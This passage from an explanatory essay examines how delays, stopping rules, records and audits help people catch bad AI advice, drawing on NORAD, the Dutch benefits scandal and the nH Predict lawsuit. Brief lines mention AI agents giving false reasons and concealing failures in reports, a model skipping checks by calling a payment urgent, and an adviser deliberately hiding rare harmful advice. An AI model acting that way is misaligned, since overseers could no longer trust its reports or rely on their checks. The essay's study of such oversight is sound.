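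Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, described what happened next in a memo to President Carter, the main part of Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within sixty seconds, officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, had noticed inconsistencies. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. An emergency conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

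The officers could check so quickly because they had a second source of data. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor while radars track the missile itself. Some of these sensors sent their data straight to the other command posts as well as to NORAD, so a fault in NORAD's computers did not corrupt every screen.

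If an outside signal arrives once a minute on average, the formula gives a 15% chance of one within ten seconds and a 99.8% chance within six minutes. In the payment office, where signals come every ten days, a six-minute delay would almost never bring one. Whether a delay counts as long depends on how quickly signals arrive, and an organisation can make them arrive sooner by giving people direct access to the evidence.

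This check still depended on officers being willing to look, but another incident made it less dependent on them. In June 1980 a faulty chip produced more false warnings, and a controller at the Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to start their engines. According to Hart and Goldwater, the command then changed its instructions. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the crews, even if he fully believed the warning.

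The 1979 incident considerably reassured Brown, who told Carter that the system corrects errors before they cascade dangerously. But Congress's auditors wrote in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings of this period had nearly caused an international crisis. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the Stanford professor Scott Sagan argued that the outcome could have been worse if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political dispute. Real launches on the satellite screens would have made the false ones harder to dismiss. As it was, ten fighters took off that day, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

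### Whether people use the time to think

New information from outside will almost never reach the payment office within ten seconds. If such a short wait helps, it must be because the clerk uses it to think. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with science questions that had two possible answers. Each participant answered a question, saw the AI's answer, decided whether to switch, and then learned which answer was right. After each question, participants rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

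In a related task, when doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. So in the science task, the researchers made participants wait ten seconds between seeing the AI's answer and making a final choice, but only when their trust was above eight. The pause reduced the share of wrong answers that highly trusting people accepted, and more of their final decisions were right.

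The pause came with a request to consider the AI's advice carefully, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the request. It may also matter that the pause was occasional. In another of their experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason showed people reasons why the AI might be wrong, and these helped less when they appeared with every question. A clerk who faced the same ten-second pause three hundred times a week might well stop using it to consider the advice.

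A delay before the advice appears, unlike one after it, gives people nothing to examine while they wait. Srinivasan and Thomason showed some distrustful participants a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, hoping they would reject good advice less often, but it did not help. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people sometimes took a slow answer as a sign that the AI was deliberating, and their trust remained high even when the answer took twenty seconds. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), however, people who watched an answer being written did not rate it detectably higher when it took longer, and long waits made them less likely to keep asking questions. Neither result shows how often people follow wrong advice, but slow answers do not seem to make people more critical, and they might make some people less so.

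*Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports that people who chose to take longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. The extra time may not have changed their minds, since people who already disagree with the AI may need longer to decide what to do. When the experimenters raised the stakes, participants took longer but tended to follow wrong advice more often, although that difference was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), also found that people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation, which can mean giving up a correct answer.

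Researchers disagree about how time pressure affects people's reliance on tools, including AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. It uses this link to test a new measure of reliance on AI, by checking whether programmers given one hour score higher than programmers given four. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe earlier findings on automation as mixed, because some studies found less reliance when time was short.

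Their own experiment suggests one reason for the disagreement. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in twenty images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates beside them. They did half of the images in each round under a time limit. In about 7% of cases, an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. This figure leaves out cases in which the expert was wrong to begin with, so it is not a deference rate. The time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger, because experts in a hurry moved further from their own estimate towards the AI's. For example, a person who first said 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% might settle on 55% instead of 50%.

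Time pressure can therefore do harm that a count of accepted errors would miss. People choosing between two answers can't settle on something in between, which may be why Shaw and Nave's thirty-second limit hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot. The clerk also has only two options, to pay or not to pay. For her, the experiments give more reason to value a three-day wait, during which warnings can arrive, than a short pause that relies on her to reconsider.

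### When waiting does harm

Waiting delays action on good advice as well as bad, and most advice is good. Suppose that 1% of recommendations to pay €48,000 are wrong and that somebody acts on every warning. Waiting one day then stops 9.5% of the wrong payments, which saves an average of about €46 per invoice. If payment is not due until next week, the wait is worthwhile because it costs nothing. If a day's delay would bring a €200 penalty, the office should pay at once. If one recommendation in ten thousand is wrong, a day's wait saves less than fifty cents per invoice.

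In an emergency, delay does more harm with each minute, and outside signals may arrive no faster than usual. A doctor with a bleeding patient cannot hold a recommendation for days, and may even want it sooner. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a paper on emergency medicine, reports an experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making any decision of their own. A hospital has good reasons to show recommendations first, but doing so gives up most of the protection that time provides.

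The officers of 1979 also had little time. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about thirty minutes, with submarine missiles possibly arriving sooner. The National Security Archive quotes a second-hand account by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, that a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A check that takes six or eight minutes barely fits in the time available. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether staff who were busy tracing false data could have dealt with a real attack that followed.

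As part of the response in June 1980, bomber crews started their engines but stayed on the ground, ready to leave while the command posts checked. Preparing without committing can make waiting less harmful wherever the preparation is easy to reverse, because people delay only the step that is hard to reverse. It also carries risks when a nervous adversary is watching.

Sometimes a person's intervention is more dangerous than the machine's error. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches of the F/A-18 from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it manually makes a crash more likely. If the computer only advised and the pilot had to act, that would add a delay and a source of error, and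 there would be no time for a warning to arrive.

Work that can wait should still wait, but an office that allows exceptions has to decide what counts as urgent. It should rely on the due date in the supplier's contract rather than the model's judgment, because a model that can skip the wait by calling a payment urgent can remove the protection, by mistake or on purpose.

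## Stopping or undoing a step that was advised

If a warning arrives after the clerk has accepted bad advice, the company may still be able to withdraw the decision before it takes effect, halt the plan between stages, or try to repair the harm afterwards. Advice-only deployment makes withdrawing and halting easier, because a person carries out each step and can decline to take the next one. It does not make physical or legal outcomes reversible. The chance to withdraw or halt also helps little if the clerk asks the same adviser whether to stop.

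### Withdrawing, halting and repairing

If the clerk schedules the €48,000 transfer for Thursday and a warning arrives on Wednesday, she can cancel it before any money leaves. She can do so only because accepting the recommendation and sending the money are separate steps, and if one click did both, she would have no pending transfer to cancel.

Now suppose the fraudster poses as a builder, and the model recommends eight monthly instalments of €6,000. If the real builder complains after the second instalment, the company can stop paying and keep the remaining €36,000. Because the clerk makes each payment herself, the payments stop if she does nothing. A system that acts on its own continues until somebody switches it off, as Knight Capital's router did. A standing order removes this advantage, because the bank then makes the payments without the clerk.

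A step can be just as hard to reverse when a person carries it out on a model's advice as when a program does. A company can ask its bank to recall a payment, but its chances of getting the money back are much the same whether a clerk or a program sent it. A surgeon who removes a healthy kidney because a model misread a scan cannot restore it. A company that signs a ten-year lease on a model's advice usually has to honour it.

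This affects the gap between *s* and *a*, the shares of wrongly approved money that the company saves with the clerk and with an acting system. Let *w* be the share that it stops before the money leaves when the clerk pays, *v* the share that it stops when the software pays, and *k* the share of the remainder that it recovers in either case. Then *s* = *w* + (1 − *w*)*k* and *a* = *v* + (1 − *v*)*k*, so:

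*s* − *a* = (*w* − *v*)(1 − *k*)

If the company stops 22% of the clerk's wrong payments and none of the software's, and then recovers 10% of the rest, the share lost for good is about 20 percentage points lower for the clerk. If it recovers 90% of the rest, the difference is about two points. So a person's ability to stop is most valuable when a mistake is least likely to be repaired.

### The value of keeping a choice open

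Economists can put a value on being able to stop before an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Because development would destroy the wilderness permanently, only preservation keeps both choices open until people know more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if there is uncertainty, the step is irreversible, and waiting gives a chance to learn.

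Suppose an irreversible step has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 600. Waiting always reduces the payoff by 10. If waiting reveals which case holds, the decision-maker takes the step only in the good case.

| Choice | Result in the good case | Result in the bad case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 100 | −600 | 30 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, then decide | 90 | −10 | 80 |
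| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 90 | −610 | 20 |

Acting now gains 30 on average, but waiting to learn gains 80. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to wait. Waiting without learning gains 20, so the quasi-option value here is 80 − 20 = 60. A later measure from the study of investment gives the net value of waiting rather than acting now, which is 80 − 30 = 50.

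The last row of the table applies when the only new information comes from the same mistaken adviser. An adviser that misjudged the case and has seen nothing new since will probably misjudge it again. The decision-maker then loses 10 by waiting, learns nothing and takes the step anyway, which is worse than acting at once.

Most real delays fall between these extremes. Suppose there are no false alarms, and let *p* be the chance that waiting exposes a bad case in time and somebody stops it. Waiting is then worth 20 + 60*p*, which is better than acting now only if *p* is more than one in six.

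Waiting also has no advantage if the step can be undone with little loss. Suppose the decision-maker acts at once, discovers the bad case and reverses it at a total loss of *c*. Acting now is then worth 90 − 0.1*c*, which is more than 80 as long as *c* is below 100. Removing a kidney does not meet this condition, but changes made in software with an undo function often do.

### Asking the same adviser whether to stop

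Suppose the clerk in this example waits a week, and there is a 50% chance that a warning will reach her if the case is bad. She doesn't know how to interpret the warning, so she asks the model whether to go ahead. If the model wrongly advises her to go ahead, she stops only if she rejects that advice. The chance of stopping a bad case is therefore 50% multiplied by the share of wrong advice that she rejects.

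| Deference rate | Chance of stopping a bad case | Value of waiting | Value of acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 35 | 30 |
| 80% | 10% | 26 | 30 |
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 30 |

Once her deference rate passes two thirds, the delay costs more than it saves. The warning is equally good in every row, but it goes to someone who hands the decision back to the model that made the error. If it went to a colleague who could stop the payment without asking the model, waiting would be worth 50 whatever her deference rate.

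The calculation assumes that the model repeats its mistake. But a mistaken model isn't trying to defend its earlier answer, so it may change its recommendation if the clerk shows it the supplier's warning. It is less likely to correct itself if she only asks whether it is sure, or if it first erred by misreading the kind of evidence she now gives it.

Long use may make the clerk less likely to raise the question. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research on AI that gives people direct answers instead of helping them think. People relied on such systems more over time, and when the systems later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made even obvious errors harder to detect. His article is a short policy piece that gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

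### Escalation of commitment

People may also find it hard to stop because they have already started. Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action "escalation of commitment". In the original experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students each played an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, while the rest learned that somebody else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other, and they divided another $20 million between the two.

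Students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money into their chosen division when it had done badly and 46.0% when it had done well. Those who had not made the first choice gave much less to a failing division. Staw concluded that people can commit more after bad results when they feel responsible for them.

Later experiments have not reliably reproduced Staw's finding that people put more money into their own earlier choice after bad results than after good ones. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, adapted his materials to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom made the first choice themselves. Averaged across the comparisons, the students put 54% of the new money into their original choice after bad results and 55% after good ones. The researchers also criticised Staw's task because his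 students did not have enough information to work out which of the two company divisions would earn more. A student could sensibly have put more money into either, so the experiment could not show that escalating was a mistake.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to Polish speakers and analysed answers from 365 of them. Participants put more money into successful divisions than failing ones, and who had made the first choice made no detectable difference. The study left out a step in which Staw's students explained their first choice in writing, which might strengthen commitment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings. Escalation may well occur in some settings, but the evidence is too mixed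 to assume that every clerk who starts a plan will struggle to stop it.

If responsibility drives escalation, people who follow an AI might escalate less, since they can blame the AI for the choice. But responsibility may matter only because people tend to like what they have chosen. In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009, *Preference-based escalation*) found that people who preferred the first choice but were not responsible for it put in about as much new money as people who were responsible. After accounting for preference, they found no further effect of responsibility. A clerk who paid the builder only because the model advised it might therefore stop easily, while a clerk who was convinced by the model's reasons might persist as if the plan were her own.

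Stopping can also damage a person's reputation. In three experiments with 3,888 people, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021, *Staying the Course*) found that people place more trust in decision-makers who stick with a course of action. A manager who halts a plan after two instalments may look unreliable, even if stopping is the right decision.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay for childcare, and the government covers part of the cost, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a family may have to return some of the money. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from experience and gave higher risk scores to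 people without Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see what information had produced a score.

When the model selected a family, the family's payments were immediately suspended, so at that step the model worked more like a system that acts than one that advises. Officials made the later decisions. They asked parents for more evidence, and they could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. A missing signature was enough for the authority to reclaim every payment the family had received, which could easily come to tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments.

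These steps gave officials several chances to stop, but they had reasons to continue. The tax authority had to seize enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, whether or not the accusations were correct. Parents were in the best position to show that an accusation was false, but when they asked what was wrong with their applications, the authority consistently refused to explain.

Many people raised the alarm before the government corrected the injustice:

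| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The tax authority starts using the model. |
| 2014–2016 | An official who handles parents' objections repeatedly tells his supervisor that the authority treats them unfairly. |
| 2016–2017 | Four public bodies warn that the benefits system can quickly push people into serious financial trouble. |
| 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advises it to stop fighting parents in court. The National Ombudsman criticises its treatment of 232 families. |
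| September 2018 | Journalists bring the affair to public attention. |
| October 2019 | The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandons its earlier support for full repayment. |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary committee calls the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice. |
| January 2021 | The government resigns. |

The government resigned more than seven years after the model was introduced and more than three years after the Ombudsman's report. The official and the lawyer saw the problem from inside but had no power to halt the recoveries. People outside the decision, including the Ombudsman, journalists, judges and members of parliament, brought about the reversal. Being outside did not guarantee that someone would correct the problem, since the Council of State had upheld the authority's strict approach for years.

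Repairing the harm was even slower. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. In 2026 the Dutch government still had a state secretary for redress, Palmen. Compensation could not undo the evictions and divorces that followed the debts.

The scandal had many causes besides the model, including harsh rules that would have hurt families however the authority selected them. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the model or report how often officials cleared a family it had selected, so the case doesn't show how often officials deferred to the model. The case is better evidence about stopping, because human officials carried out most of the steps, yet for years their presence did little to end the recoveries. Parents and journalists could have complained about a fully automated system too. But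 two officials later told parliament what had happened inside the authority, and that is one difference software might not have made.

### Keeping reversal usable

The Dutch recoveries had stages, but a case could move from one to the next without new evidence that the accusation was true. A stage helps when it produces information useful for the next decision. Suppose the step worth 30 can begin at a tenth of its size, and this small start shows which case holds. The small start gains 10 or loses 60, and delaying the other nine tenths reduces the result by 9. The average result is 75, compared with 30 for taking the whole step at once. The first stage itself produces the information, so it helps even when nobody would have sent a warning.

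In the payment office, the company could pay a new supplier a small first instalment and then phone to ask whether it arrived. The clerk should use the number in the signed contract, because the number on the invoice may belong to a fraudster, who would confirm the payment.

The company should also decide in advance what would make it stop. The rule might be that no second instalment goes out until the supplier has confirmed the first, whatever the model recommends. That way the clerk doesn't have to decide under pressure whether a worry is serious enough to stop. In an early experiment on reducing escalation, setting minimum targets in advance was among the most effective methods. Judging people on how they decide rather than on results also did well in that experiment, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a record of attempts to repeat it, lists a failed replication for that method.

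A stopping rule has to trigger an actual stop, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not do. The Dutch €3,000 threshold was also fixed in advance, but it automatically made the treatment of families harsher. The same threshold could have been used to protect them by sending large claims to a fresh reviewer before the authority demanded any money.

Someone other than the clerk who accepted the model's advice should have the power to stop the payment. Suppliers' complaints should go to that person first, so that the response to a warning doesn't depend on how much the clerk trusts the model. Bringing in a second person may not be enough, given what Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found about people who already favour a plan. A colleague who starts by reading the model's argument for the payment may come to favour it too, so she should look at the complaint and the supplier file before she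 sees the recommendation.

The person with the power to stop a step also needs to be able to use it. Spatola argues that people's right to override an AI must work in practice as well as on paper. If halting a payment takes four signatures and counts against her productivity target, she will rarely do it. A legal right to human review lets the affected person ask for a halt, but somebody in the office still has to be free to grant it.

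Finally, the office has to decide what stopping means in each case. For a suspicious invoice, the safe choice is usually to hold the money. Withholding childcare benefits harms a family that depends on them, so the safe choice there is to keep paying while somebody investigates. In medicine, abruptly stopping some drugs can be dangerous, so a doctor who doubts the advice to prescribe one may have to reduce the dose gradually. If the office settles this before the plan starts, the person with the power to halt it will know which steps to stop and which to continue.

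## The record of what the AI advised

If nobody stops the €48,000 payment in time, the company can still find out how it happened, provided the office recorded the AI's advice. The company can use that record to correct the system for later cases or to prove what happened in this one. Both uses come after the money has gone, so they can't prevent the first harm. The record is still useful if the clerk deferred to the AI, but an auditor who trusts the same model will overlook many of the errors in the recorded advice.

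### What the record needs to contain

Suppose the clerk pays the fraudster in March and the company investigates in September. The investigators need seven items, and each missing item leaves a question that they can't settle:

| Item | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| The question and the data supplied | Whether the model misread a genuine invoice or correctly read a forged one |
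| The exact advice | Whether the clerk followed the model or departed from it |
| The model version | Which other payments the same fault may have affected |
| What the clerk saw, and for how long | Whether a warning reached her screen, and whether she had time to read it |
| Her decision | How often she follows wrong advice |
| Her reasons | Whether she checked the account or simply agreed |
| The outcome | Whether the advice was wrong |

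An acting system can log most of this too, apart from the items about the clerk.

The office has to save the advice word for word because it may not be able to get the same advice again. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and by September its developer may have replaced it. Asking the model why it recommended the payment is no substitute for the saved advice. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions, and can write reports that conceal failures. Even an explanation saved in March is better evidence of what the clerk read than of what caused the error.

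The clerk may also have seen something different from what the model wrote. If the model mentioned the changed account number on a second page that her screen never showed, a file containing only the model's full output would make her look careless. The viewing time can also be evidence against her. A clerk who approved an invoice four seconds after it appeared did not compare it with the supplier file, even if the office lists the payment as "reviewed by a human".

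Reasons are the hardest item to record honestly. If the software makes the clerk give a reason three hundred times a week, she will probably type "checked, OK" or have the model write something for her. The office would get better evidence by logging what she did, such as whether she opened the supplier file or phoned the number in the contract. The log wouldn't show what she was thinking, but she is less likely to phone a supplier out of habit than to type "checked, OK".

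### Auditing a sample

Checking every record would mean doing much of the work twice, so an auditor usually takes a random sample. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *m* the share of wrong recommendations that the auditor accepts as right. A random case then exposes an error with probability *e*(1 − *m*), and the chance that *n* cases expose none is:

(1 − *e*(1 − *m*))ⁿ

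If 1% of recommendations are wrong and an auditor recognises every error, she needs to check 299 random cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she accepts 80% of wrong advice, she will find an error in only 0.2% of cases on average, and she needs to check 1,497.

| Wrong advice the auditor accepts | Cases needed | Hours at five minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | 25 |
| 50% | 598 | 50 |
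| 80% | 1,497 | 125 |
| 100% | No number is enough | – |

At 80%, deference makes the audit five times dearer, but the audit still works. The payment office produces 1,497 records in about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally hard to spot. Suppose instead that the auditor always recognises one kind of error, which makes up a fifth of the total, and never recognises the rest. She still needs to check 1,497 cases to find an error, but checking more cases will never reveal the other four-fifths.

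A clean audit can also reassure the office too much. If an auditor who recognises every error finds none in 299 cases, the office can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of recommendations are wrong. If she accepts 80% of errors, the same result only shows that the error rate is probably below about 5%. In the payment office, that could mean up to fifteen bad recommendations a week instead of up to three. The office can estimate the auditor's own deference rate by planting canaries, the known errors described earlier, in her sample.

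Auditors can save effort by looking where errors are common. If 5% of recommendations to pay a new account number are wrong, an auditor who misses 80% of those errors needs to check only 299 such recommendations to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But even a perfect auditor would need to check almost 30,000 random cases to have the same chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000. This is a serious weakness if an adviser deliberately hides rare harmful advice among good advice.

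An office that can't check a bigger sample takes longer to find errors. If the auditor checks fifty new records a week, she finds her first error after two weeks on average if she recognises every error, and after ten weeks if she accepts 80% of them as correct. By then the model has made about six wrong recommendations in the first case and thirty in the second. Finding an error also helps only if somebody then fixes the cause. Knight Capital, for example, had a record in the form of 97 emails, but nobody acted on them.

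### Recording how the advice turned out

The auditor's opinion matters much less if the record includes the outcome. Once the real supplier complains that its money never came, nobody has to judge whether the invoice looked genuine. The company can then search its records for other cases where the same model version recommended paying a recently changed account. It may find payments that the clerk has not yet sent or that the bank can still recall.

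Outcomes are often harder to interpret than a missing payment. A patient who recovers after her doctor follows the AI's advice might have recovered anyway. Following the advice can also make it look right. If an AI predicts that a patient will leave a nursing home after 17 days, and her insurer stops paying on day 17, she may well leave because she can't afford to stay. The prediction would then look accurate, so to check the AI, the insurer would have to record something else, such as whether she fell at home or returned to hospital.

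### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns nH Predict, a tool that makes this kind of prediction. It was developed by naviHealth, which the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient with a database of six million others and estimates how long she will need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. Insurers use it in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to government health insurance for older Americans. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, and the plaintiffs now seek to represent patients across the country.

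In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group maintains that people make the decisions. It says care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use the estimate to help choose when to review a patient's need for care. They can approve more care, but only a doctor, called a medical director, can refuse it. The company says these doctors assess each patient individually without relying on the tool.

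The patients' lawyers, however, allege in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that the tool's "recommendations" dictate coverage in practice, and that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from them. If that is true, the doctor's signature shows who formally refused the care but little about how the company reached the decision.

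Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees for a 2023 series listed on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They report that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the tool projected, and narrowed the target to less than 1% in 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target allowed them fewer than 101 days in total. The company replied that this was one of several performance measures and that it did not apply the target to any individual patient's care.

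A target like this makes the record less useful for checking the tool. An office can measure how much people defer to the AI by comparing their decisions with its advice, but if managers penalise any difference, staff learn to defer. The outcomes also become poor evidence, because the estimates will look accurate if staff have steered stays towards them.

The files also cast doubt on the sign-offs. In 2021 employees complained that a doctor kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. According to Ross and Herman, a supervisor answered that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A naviHealth manager told the reporters that the company did not know of this complaint and that it trains doctors to read every document in a case. A log of which documents the doctor opened, and for how long, could largely settle that dispute.

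Ross and Herman also describe a case in which the file showed that the doctor had the estimate. The tool predicted that Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. A naviHealth medical director cited the estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and the insurer stopped paying on day 17. More than a year later, after Walter had spent her life savings, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars. Walter is not a plaintiff in the Minnesota case.

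No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced UnitedHealth's doctors. In February 2025 a judge allowed the patients to argue that the company broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated and disciplined staff. But the court refused to make UnitedHealth release the tool's data, rules and source code, because it did not consider them relevant to a contract claim. The patients may therefore never learn why the tool gave a particular estimate.

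The court also ordered the company to name the medical directors and care coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 patients. If those 300 are a random sample and the evidence shows how staff reached each decision, reviewing them would have a 95% chance of finding a practice that affected only 1% of patients. In May 2026 the court gave the company more time to produce the documents (*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026). Over the summer the case moved towards a decision on whether it can proceed on behalf of all affected patients, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

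### What appeals and refusal rates can show

The most quoted number in the dispute is the lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* explains that this claim is based on how many refusals reviewers later reversed. The lawsuit also says that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the 90% figure is not an error rate for all refusals.

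The US health department's inspector general has firmer figures on appeals, but they may not concern nH Predict. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers June 2024 requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those appealed (97% where naviHealth had issued the refusal). Insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all refusals, but the appeals don't show how many of the others were wrong. HEALTH CARE un-covered treats the reversals as evidence about the algorithm, but UnitedHealth says that care coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023 and that doctors never relied on it to refuse them.

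Refusal rates also don't show whether AI advice changed decisions. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its reviews. The staff had more than 280,000 pages from three insurers, but the report leaves open whether predictive technology or human discretion led to the refusals. To find out, investigators would need to know what advice each reviewer saw and what the reviewer would have decided without it. A log can record the advice, but it can show the reviewer's independent judgement only if the reviewer enters it before seeing the advice.

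### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act (2024) will make some logging compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits, but not AI that checks supplier invoices. Three articles set out the main duties:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
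- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control.
- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to do the same with the logs it controls.

Both have to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is a short time to keep evidence of what happened in one case. Gene Lokken, the first patient named in the Minnesota lawsuit, broke his leg in May 2022, and the lawsuit began 18 months later. EU law does not apply there, but an insurer that kept logs for only six months would have deleted those of his case before anyone sued.

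Article 12 lists the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act is less specific. A bank could probably comply without recording what a loan officer saw on her screen or why she agreed with the AI.

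These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amending EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Missing logs and privacy

Missing records can mislead an auditor because they are rarely missing at random. If the software crashes on unusual invoices and logs nothing, the remaining records make the model look better than it is. The office can find such gaps by comparing its logs with a list that the model does not control. If the bank statement shows 300 payments and the office has 290 records, the auditor should start with the ten payments without records.

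A complete record also creates a privacy risk. A hospital's log might contain a patient's diagnosis, the AI's advice and the doctor's doubts about it. Keeping less data reduces what a thief could steal, but it may also remove what a patient needs to prove her case. A hospital can often correct the system using a sample with the names removed, but a patient proving her case needs her own record. If the hospital kept only a random tenth of its logs, it would have no record for nine patients in ten. To reduce the privacy risk, a hospital could store names separately from the rest of the log and let only a few people reconnect them.

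The people a decision affects also need to see the record. The lawsuit claims that staff could not share nH Predict's reports with patients or their doctors. A Wisconsin lawyer told Ross and Herman that she often found the report only after filing a legal complaint, although naviHealth said it routinely shares the findings. A patient who sees the estimate while still in the nursing home can point out what it omits, such as the stairs at home, before the insurer stops paying.

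## A person who is answerable in law

A record of the advice helps an injured person most if she can use it to sue somebody. Liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, can deter carelessness, because people who expect to pay for their mistakes try harder to avoid them. It can also compensate the injured person and force disclosure, as when the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict. Deterrence depends most on the judgement of the person who follows the advice, because the threat of liability can't improve her decision unless she is able to make a better one.

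Suppose a doctor never doubts a model's advice and prescribes the wrong drug because of it. The threat of a lawsuit did not protect the patient, who can still sue the doctor or the hospital, which in most legal systems is liable for its employees' mistakes at work. A court can order either of them to produce the record. Compensation is less certain than disclosure, because under the ordinary law of negligence the patient has to show that the doctor took less than reasonable care. The doctor may reply that any reasonable colleague would have followed the same tool, and this defence gets stronger as following such tools becomes normal.

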